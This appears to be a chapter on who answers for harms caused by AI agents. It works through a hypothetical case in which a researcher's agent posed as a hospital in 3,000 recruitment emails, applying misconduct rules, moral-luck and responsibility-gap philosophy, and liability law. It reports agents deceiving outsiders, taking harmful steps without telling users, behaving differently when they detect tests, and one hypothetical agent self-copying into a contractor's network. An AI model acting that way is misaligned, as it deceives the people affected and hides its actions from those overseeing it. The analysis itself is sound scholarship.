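A panel could ask the agent why it posed as a hospital. It would probably get a fluent answer, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation without reporting what caused its behaviour. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A for new questions, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. An agent's explanation is more useful as a lead than as proof of what caused its behaviour. If the agent says it got the idea from a document in the mailbox, the panel can look for that document.

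What the agent wrote at the time is better evidence, though it may omit the most important facts. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary software through a screen. In one set of tests on DeepSeek models, server records showed that the agent always loaded the page with the decisive fact before it acted, yet it confirmed the harmful step in 39% to 87% of runs. Across three groups of runs, agents took the harmful step and told the user nothing in 14.5% to 76.7% of cases, and took it but told the user in at most 1.6%. A log can therefore prove that the agent received a warning even when the principal never did. If Dr A's agent sent her no warning, that supports her claim that she did not know about the hospital's name.

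A panel can also replay the task with simulated recipients. Suppose the agent impersonates a hospital in 15 of 20 replays, but in only one of 20 when the instruction forbids it. The impersonation was then a likely outcome, and a one-line ban would probably have prevented it. The UK AI Security Institute used replays in much the same way after the attack in July 2026.

If the agent behaves well in all 20 replays, the panel still cannot rule out a substantial risk. An agent that impersonates someone in 14% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 20 without doing so. The agent may also behave differently in the replays because the developer has updated the model or because it detects a test. Most importantly, a replay can show that the risk was high but not that Dr A knew it, because she did not have the replay results on Monday.

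*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) offers a more formal way to judge whether an agent acted intentionally. The method compares the agent's chance of bringing about an outcome with the highest and lowest chances it could have produced by behaving differently:

intention quotient = (actual chance − lowest chance) ÷ (highest chance − lowest chance)

If an agent could have made deception anywhere from 10% to 90% likely, and its behaviour made it 82% likely, the quotient is (0.82 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.9. A quotient above an upper threshold is evidence of intention, and one below a lower threshold is evidence against it. If the quotient falls between the two, or the agent had little influence over the outcome, the method returns "not enough evidence". It then generates and tests alternative scenarios until it reaches a conclusion or a preset limit.

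Panels could usefully copy the willingness to stop without reaching an answer. But the calculation needs a model to supply the probabilities, and that model would be hard to build for emails to 3,000 strangers. Even a score of 1 would describe only the agent's aim, not Dr A's.

### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it, without treating the AI as a legal person. The goals the system pursues stand in for intention, its ability to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safeguards for care. They draw a graph of the people, organisations and AI systems involved, and weight each link by what these features suggest about the person's contribution.

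The method works best when people deliberately built the harmful feature. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government alleged that the software used competing landlords' confidential data and that RealPage's "pricing advisors" pressed landlords to follow its recommendations. If that is true, the software's purpose and design are good evidence of what the company wanted. The hospital emails are different because, as far as we know, nobody designed the agent to impersonate anyone. Inferring the developer's intention from that behaviour would mean mistaking a failure of training for a plan. Mukherjee and Chang accept that some unexpected behaviour may be hard to trace to a design choice, and they would find no fault if the harm was truly unforeseeable.

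Mukherjee and Chang's account of foresight makes fault too easy to prove. They suggest that developers should answer for risks reflected in the training data. But large language models are usually trained on much of the public internet, which describes almost every known kind of fraud, so this standard would treat developers as having foreseen nearly everything. They would also use a system's own risk warnings as evidence against a developer that ignored them. That is fair in an individual case, but it gives developers a reason not to build such warnings. Mukherjee and Chang partly offset this incentive by counting good safeguards in the developer's favour.

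The main difficulty in Dr A's case is that they judge users against the system's "known or knowable" features. What she could have found out bears on gross negligence, but ORI requires that she actually knew of the risk. A panel could still use their three headings to decide what to request from the developer and the university, as long as it then asks separately who knew what.

### Responses short of a misconduct finding

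A panel that finds no misconduct can still act. In Denmark, institutions handle questionable research practice, which means breaches of accepted standards of responsible research. They reported 19 such cases for 2025, according to the annual report on questionable practice by Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed. Only four ended with an explicit finding of questionable practice. Another, about text copied into a book, ended when one of the two researchers admitted the fault and promised to correct it.

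Even this lesser finding requires some fault. In one case, a committee criticised an article's first author for using someone's data without agreement or proper credit. It cleared the co-authors, who had relied on the first author's judgement about credit.

Besides misconduct, Norwegian panels must always consider whether the institution's system failed and whether the work needs correction. In the case of the invented references, the Commission found no system failure but wanted the articles replaced with corrected versions. Separating these questions suits delegated work because a panel can have a falsehood corrected without first finding anyone guilty of misconduct.

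For Dr A, the equivalent steps would be a correction to all 3,000 recipients, training in the use of agents, and a rule that a person must approve messages to outsiders. The proposed charge of grossly negligent failure to supervise would be more serious than these steps but less serious than a misconduct finding.

### Responses to misconduct

After a misconduct finding, US federal regulations (eCFR) allow HHS to reprimand a researcher, require her to certify that her submissions are authentic, or place her grant under supervision. HHS can also restrict her spending, end the grant, recover money or keep her off advisory bodies. Debarment, which excludes someone from federal funding for a period, requires separate proceedings under other rules.

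These measures are supposed to be remedial, so it makes sense to match them to what went wrong. A principal who let an agent run unsupervised needs a condition requiring supervision more than a ban on sitting on committees. A certification requirement would suit someone who submitted data an agent had invented, because she would have to check the data before signing.

ORI also considers whether the misconduct was knowing or reckless, whether it was part of a pattern, how much impact it had and whether the respondent accepts responsibility. No single factor is decisive. Blaming others counts against a respondent, which could be unfair to someone who delegated. If Dr A says that the agent chose the hospital's name, she is giving the panel a relevant fact. She would be evading responsibility only if she also denied that her own choices mattered.

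### Moral luck

Suppose another researcher, Dr C, gave the same agent the same instruction. He too had read the report and set no approval step. His agent happened to send 3,000 honest emails. Dr A and Dr C were equally careless, but only Dr A's agent deceived anyone.

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this kind of case famous in two 1976 papers, both called *Moral Luck*. Nagel began with the common belief that people deserve blame only for what they control. He compared two drivers who neglect their brakes. One gets home safely, while the other kills a child who runs into the road. The second driver had no control over the child, yet most people blame him far more. Nagel did not think we could simply correct this as a mistake, because much else about us also depends on luck, including our characters and the situations we face. If we discount everything a person did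 not control, there may be nothing left to judge.

Williams was more interested in how people judge their own decisions. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art. Whether the painter can justify this to himself depends on whether he succeeds, which he cannot know when he leaves. Similarly, Dr C may look back on his Monday with satisfaction and Dr A with horror, and neither reaction is irrational. But a panel judging them from outside has no reason to share Dr C's relief.

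A respectable argument for penalising only Dr A comes from David Lewis's *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), which compares heavier punishment for unlucky wrongdoers to a lottery in which everyone equally guilty runs the same risk. If 25 equally careless principals each run a 4% risk of causing harm, one of them will cause it on average. A three-year restriction on that one gives each of the 25 an expected restriction of 0.04 × 36 = 1.44 months, or about six weeks. The lottery treats them equally beforehand and takes less work than investigating all 25. But a misconduct finding also describes what a person did, and the description of Dr C's carelessness should not depend on chance.

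The size of the harm should therefore not affect the finding of fault, but it may affect what each must repair. It can also be evidence of carelessness, because dangerous arrangements cause harm more often, though here the panel already knows that the arrangements were the same. Any restriction meant to prevent a repeat should apply to both, since Dr C is just as likely to cause harm next time. The American list of factors gives impact some weight in choosing the response, which makes sense for corrections but less so for the length of a supervision requirement.

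In Denmark and Norway, whether there was misconduct at all can depend on how important the breach was. Denmark excludes fabrication, falsification and plagiarism that "only had minor importance" for the research, as ENRIO's *Country Report Denmark* translates the rule. Norway requires a serious breach, and the six invented references did not qualify because real literature supported nearly everything in the text.

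Some of this is within an author's control, because an author can see whether a passage belongs to the background or the results and can check the results more carefully. But the Norwegian supervisor had not noticed that the references were false, and was partly lucky that most of them corresponded to real works. If the claims had been invented as well, the same failure to check could have led to a misconduct finding.

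A threshold of importance is still a reasonable way to keep trivial cases away from a national board. It is unfair only if everyone below it escapes scrutiny, and the institutions' power to deal with questionable practice can prevent that. The Danish exclusion is based on importance to the research rather than harm to people, so a falsehood that distorted a result could count even if it hurt nobody, while exposing 40 people's medical details would not count by itself.

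### The recruitment case decided

These verdicts apply the research rules by analogy.

**United States.** Under ORI's standard, Dr A did not commit misconduct. Recruiting people in a hospital's name departs significantly from accepted practice, but the evidence does not show that she knew of a risk of deception in this task, because nobody has established which rules the model broke in the tests. Because the institution has the burden of proof, this gap counts in her favour. The result would change if she had read a passage in the report about the model deceiving outsiders to fill a quota. A committee could then infer indifference from the absence of any safeguard. Under the NSF Inspector General's broader definition, she might be reckless even if she had not read that passage.

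**Denmark.** She committed misconduct. Letting the agent email thousands of strangers without limits or checks was grossly negligent even if she never thought of impersonation, especially as she knew that its model sometimes broke rules. The deception was also important to the research, because the project found its participants through those emails. If she had discarded every response to them and recruited again honestly before using any data, the deception would have had little importance for the research, and her university could have treated the case as questionable practice. A real Danish complaint would probably start as a questionable-practice case anyway. In 2025 an institution used that procedure for a complaint that a researcher had given patients too little information before enrolling them in a drug trial, though it found no fault.

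**Norway.** Dr A also committed misconduct under Norwegian law, and the analogy is closer because the Norwegian definition includes other serious breaches of research ethics. Enough minor breaches can together count as serious, and her agent sent 3,000 messages. The higher standard of proof does not help her, since her instruction, the settings and the log establish the main facts. If the university had assured her that it had restricted the agent to an approved text, relying on that assurance would have been ordinary negligence at most, which is not misconduct. If it were unclear whether she had received the assurance, the requirement of a clear preponderance would favour her.

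A suitable response would be much the same in all three countries. Dr A should correct the false emails, take training and, for perhaps a year, have someone approve her agents' messages to outsiders. These facts do not justify excluding her from funding. In the United States, her university could impose these conditions under its own rules, and its decision would stand even without an ORI finding. If the university learned how Dr C had run his agent, it should require him to complete the same training and year of approvals.

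## When nobody was culpable

Dr A was at fault because she didn't take easy precautions. Suppose instead that she had. She wrote the invitation herself, limited the agent to 100 emails a day, and had a second model check its answers to people's questions. She had tested that model on similar work. Her university tried the agent on recruitment before licensing it, and the developer published its test results in full. On Wednesday a recipient asks whether the local hospital is running the survey. The agent wrongly replies that it is, then tells 11 other people the same, and the second model misses the error. Several of the 12 send medical details before Dr A notices and stops the agent.

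A misconduct panel should clear this careful Dr A, and on these facts it would have no grounds to criticise the university or the developer. The agent still deceived 12 people. Some philosophers think such a harm leaves a responsibility gap, because it seems to call for blame but nobody deserves any.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The term comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The argument has five steps:

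1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has control. The operating manual specifies what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for departures from the manual.
3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control a particular action.
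4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for that action.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, so it will face more and more harms for which nobody is responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in a tall building learn from its traffic and leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the system had been adjusting itself to the building. The manufacturer also could not have removed such errors in advance, because the lifts learn by trial and error.

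With today's agents, by contrast, the developer has usually finished training the model before anyone like Dr A uses it, and the model does not retrain itself on her project. Its particular actions are still hard to predict, because they depend on everything it reads as it works. Dr A could not predict what the agent would say about the hospital, but she still had some control, because she could have stopped it from answering questions at all.

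She also had some idea of how often it went wrong. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out errors. That is true, but people can deserve blame for taking an unreasonable risk without knowing the outcome. The claim that society cannot do without learning machines is also more plausible for Matthias's examples of planetary exploration and medical diagnosis than for survey invitations, which an ordinary mail-merge program can send.

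Another of Matthias's examples is a problem for his argument. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and the 20-minute signal delay. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. If a vehicle that steers itself falls into the same hole, it isn't obvious why anyone should be blamed for that loss when nobody was to blame for the first.

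Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, avoids this difficulty by starting with harms that clearly do call for someone to answer. For Sparrow, a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and he considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers.** They are not responsible if they took care and warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. Besides, a machine that makes its own choices may depart from anything they intended.
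- **The commanding officer.** An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land off target. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for its choice.
- **The machine.** Holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that such machines will lack for the foreseeable future.

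Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares them with child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions to escape their commanders' control but are too young to answer for what they do.

The conclusion depends on how autonomous the machine is, and in 2007 Sparrow thought existing weapons were still close to artillery. Dr A's agent is harder to classify, since it chose what to say about the hospital. But Sparrow also assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. Even if that is right, other people can be responsible for their own actions. The mentor of the researcher who invented plant compounds was, and most people would blame a commander who sent children into battle, whatever the children then decided to do.

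John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates two gaps that Matthias treats together. A compensation gap arises when nobody has to pay the victim, and the law can fill it fairly easily. A retribution gap arises when people want to punish somebody but nobody deserves it, and it is harder to fill. When people suffer harm, they look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and experiments suggest that they want the punishment to match the degree of blame. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, but they lack the mental capacities that would make them blameworthy. Their makers did not intend or recklessly ignore the harm if the machine learned to behave in ways they could not expect, and any blame they do deserve is spread thinly over large teams. Danaher therefore expects robots to create retribution gaps.

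Danaher concedes that strict justice is satisfied, because no guilty person has gone free, but he worries that people will find a scapegoat. His version is the most convincing of the three because it assumes only that people want more punishment than anyone deserves. If newspapers reported that a university's AI had posed as a hospital, a panel would be under pressure to find even the careful Dr A grossly negligent. Danaher also worries that companies might design robots to attract blame the companies deserve. He cites a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds, in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy.

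### Replies to the argument

One reply is that somebody always took the risk. According to Sparrow, the armed forces prefer this approach, under which the officer who sends a weapon into action accepts that it may go wrong. On this view, people can be responsible for a particular action without having controlled it. This justifies blaming a careless principal. The original Dr A deserved blame for the risk she took on Monday, even though she could not predict the emails. But the careful Dr A is still not culpable, because taking a reasonable risk, such as driving a car with good brakes, is not a fault.

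Daniel Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that harm caused by machines leaves no gap in responsibility. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument in two cases. If we can trace responsibility to a human, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting object of blame, then it is a mistake to demand that someone be blamed, so there is still no gap. This seems right about culpability, and it applies to present-day agents without any assumptions about how they learn. But the 12 recipients may reasonably want an explanation and some compensation, and neither demand depends on finding someone to blame.

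*Find the Gap* partly agrees with Tigard and adds that people often lack full knowledge and control in ordinary life. If that removed responsibility, we could not make sense of holding humans responsible either. No supervisor in the misconduct cases knew everything a student or colleague was doing, yet panels could still tell careful supervisors from careless ones.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), also deny that there is a gap in responsibility. They think that nobody is to blame for some harms from machines, and that people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They see the real problem as a "control gap", which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. This view suits present-day agents well because people can measure and change the risk an agent poses. A company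 that let one of the worst cheaters in Gray Swan's tests write to strangers would have a control gap and would probably bear some blame. It is hard to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the people who bear the risk should have some say.

Others accept that nobody was at fault but deny that responsibility always depends on fault. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), Champagne and Tonkens propose that someone who takes a prestigious office should agree in advance to answer for what autonomous weapons do. Maximilian Kiener rejects this in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) because it would make the office-holder liable to blame and punishment. He proposes instead that people can make themselves answerable for a harm by declaring that they are, before or after it happens, much as they can give permission by consenting.

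Kiener's version is better. Agreeing to accept punishment does not make a careful officer careless. But Dr A, who was careful, can write to the 12 recipients, tell them what her agent did and why she had trusted it, and apologise. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We do not blame him for the death, but we would think less of him if he felt no worse about it than a bystander. Kiener (2025) has since argued that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. That is believable if it means that Dr A, the university and the developer should each explain themselves, but wrong if it means that they are all to blame.

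Danaher (2022) argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Some choices are tragic because two duties conflict and whoever decides must fail in one of them, as when a doctor has one ventilator for two patients. People cope by pretending that the choice was easy, handing it to someone else, or making it and living with the consequences. Handing it to a machine might spare a person that burden, but only if we accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome. Danaher also admits that some machines could make tragic choices more burdensome. The argument has little to do with Dr A's case. Her agent faced no tragic choice, because telling the truth about who was running the survey did not conflict with any duty to recruit people.

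### Paying without blame

None of these replies gets the recipients any money. Vicarious liability is the oldest legal way to compensate them without blaming the person who pays. An employer can owe compensation for an employee's wrong, however carefully it chose and supervised the employee, if the wrong was sufficiently connected with the job. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that American law excludes an independent course of conduct that was not meant to serve any purpose of the employer. If a human assistant had told recipients that the hospital was running the survey, the lie would have served the project's purpose, so the university would probably have been liable.

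Vicarious liability is hard to apply to an AI agent because it requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong. If an employee hurts someone in a blameless accident, the employer is not vicariously liable. An AI agent has no legal duties of its own, so a court needs another way to decide whether its behaviour counts as a wrong.

*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, suggests judging AI by objective standards rather than by intent. Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended, and companies might escape those rules by using software that has no intentions. Under an objective standard, a court could treat a system as intending the foreseeable results of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. Whichever standard the court used, the legal duties would fall on the people and companies that design,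 deploy and use the system.

If Dr A was careful, whether anybody has to pay depends on whose behaviour the court assesses. A reasonable assistant would not have said that the hospital was running the survey, so somebody has to pay if the court assesses the agent's behaviour, but nobody does if it asks only whether the humans took reasonable care. Assessing the agent's behaviour seems fairer to the recipients. They would have had a claim if a person had lied to them, and the university should not be able to remove that claim by replacing the person with software.

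Strict liability requires no proof that anyone behaved badly, and the law has long applied it to people who keep wild animals or use explosives. Danaher suggests a public insurance fund as another option. The fund would help victims even if nobody could identify the agent's owner, but it would give owners less reason to prevent harm.

### What the law does now

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out an AI system's autonomy as a defence. Defendants can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so the law does not make anyone strictly liable. If the 12 recipients sued for negligence, Dr A could not defend herself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but she could still win by showing that she had been careful.

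The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning, and may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But a manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damage to property and the destruction of data. People who suffer only a loss of privacy would have to rely on data protection law.

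Courts have been reluctant to let companies disclaim responsibility for their AI's output. The German court that held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026 called them "above all an expression of Google's business activities", according to Schneier. Two years earlier, Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Both rulings concern statements a company made to the public through its own service, which makes them easier cases than one involving an agent that a researcher borrowed from her university. But they suggest that the university could not avoid responsibility by calling the agent an independent actor.

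Schneier estimates that, with an error rate of about 10%, Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The true number is probably lower, because not every search produces a summary. Most errors do no harm, but at this scale, rules about who pays matter even when each mistake is small.

In the United States, where the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Existing law does not go that far, because it often requires proof of negligence or intent. The main federal law against hacking requires intent. Stanciuc reported a warning from the law professor Gabriel Weil that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human without anyone being liable. In October the administration's Super Intelligence Force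 told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm. This demand does not depend on fault, but victims cannot enforce it in court.

After the July 2026 break-ins by AI agents, members of Congress proposed new liability rules. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. It would not help anyone harmed by a careful developer's model. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators of both parties to hold makers and users civilly and criminally liable when people misuse advanced models. A criminal conviction condemns a person, so it should require proof of fault, whatever the rule for compensation.

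### Companies run by AI

Even a strict rule does not help a victim who cannot find out whose agent caused the harm. Hugging Face was at first in this position after the July break-in. Arbel and colleagues describe a future household that asks its AI to speed up the internet connection. The AI creates 17 copies of itself and calls on models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which of them made the decision.

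Arbel and colleagues want the law to identify agents in two ways. "Thin" identification connects each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty reaches the system that misbehaved. They think the law needs both because humans can take due care and still be unable to predict or monitor what their agents do. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be absurd for the law to hold only Wal-Mart liable, because the employee knew about the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out.

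One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. It could act only by using a secure digital certificate, so its actions could be traced to its owners. Because the company would own the money and computing power its AI managers need, those managers would have a reason to avoid incurring damages and to give authority only to systems that shared their goals. Companies that chose those systems badly would run out of resources and disappear.

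Tracing actions to human owners would be useful now, even without the rest of the scheme. The incentives are less promising for an agent like Dr A's, which works for five days and owns nothing. A threat to its assets could influence an agent that was deciding whether to lie, but not one that made an honest mistake about the hospital's role. Arbel and colleagues avoid claiming that AI systems are conscious, and they intend their penalties to change behaviour. Fining an A-corp would therefore do little to satisfy the public desire for retribution that Danaher describes.

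Compensation could be a problem too. Arbel and colleagues would hold the human owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. If careful owners are not liable, victims can collect only what the A-corp has. An A-corp with $500 could not pay for a $20,000 loss, so the law would need to require insurance or minimum capital. Otherwise, a careless owner might also use an A-corp to protect their own money from liability for risky work.

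The choice of rule matters a great deal to the 12 people whom the careful Dr A's agent deceived. Unless otherwise noted, the table's entries apply where the law puts a monetary value on their loss of privacy.

| Rule | Likely result for the 12 recipients |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence, with or without AB 316 | Nothing, because everyone took reasonable care |
| Vicarious liability, judging the agent as if it were an assistant | The university pays |
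| EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing for loss of privacy alone |
| Developer liability despite reasonable care, as in Trahan's draft | The developer pays, if the final law covers this kind of harm |
| A-corp | The A-corp pays, up to the value of its assets and any insurance |

### Does liability without fault punish the careful?

Making the careful Dr A pay $20,000 would feel like a punishment to her, even if the court said it was not. This objection is much weaker if her university pays, since it gains from its researchers' use of agents and can insure itself. On the figures used with the Hand formula, two hours of checking reduces a 4% risk to 0.16%. About one careful principal in 625 would cause a $20,000 loss, so each would need to contribute $32 to cover it, plus the insurer's costs. Real premiums might be much higher while insurers know little about how agents fail.

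Strict liability need not make people take excessive precautions either, as Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) explains. A third hour of checking would still cost more than it saved, so Dr A should stop after two hours under either rule. But the choice of rule can affect whether she has a reason to use the agent at all. Two hours of checking cost $120 and the remaining risk costs another $32, for a total of $152. Suppose the agent saves the project $140 compared with a mail-merge program. Under a negligence rule, Dr A has a reason to use the agent, because strangers bear the $32. Under strict liability, the project bears the full $152, so she has a reason to use the mail-merge program.

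This is a good argument for strict liability when an agent acts on strangers who get nothing from it. It is less persuasive when the people at risk also benefit from the agent and have agreed to its use, since they can weigh the risk for themselves. Strict liability could also discourage useful work that mainly benefits the public. A researcher who uses an agent to find patients for a free treatment might stop because her university would pay for every failure and receive none of the benefit. A public fund would make more sense in such cases.

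### Can payment replace deserved blame?

The opposite worry is that companies will avoid deserved blame by paying. A victim who does not have to prove fault has less reason to find out what the company knew, and a settlement may keep the evidence private. People may even start to see the payment as a fee for permission to cause the harm. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found something like this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When day-care centres in Israel began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

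The finding does not show that compensation always makes people careless, because the fine was small and gave parents something they wanted in return. A $20,000 award would deter a research project much more, though perhaps not a company worth billions. Because compensation may not deter everyone, a settlement should not end a misconduct inquiry or prevent the institution from handing over logs and test results. If the original Dr A's university compensated everyone who had sent medical details, a panel would still need to ask why she had let the agent write to 3,000 strangers without an approval step.
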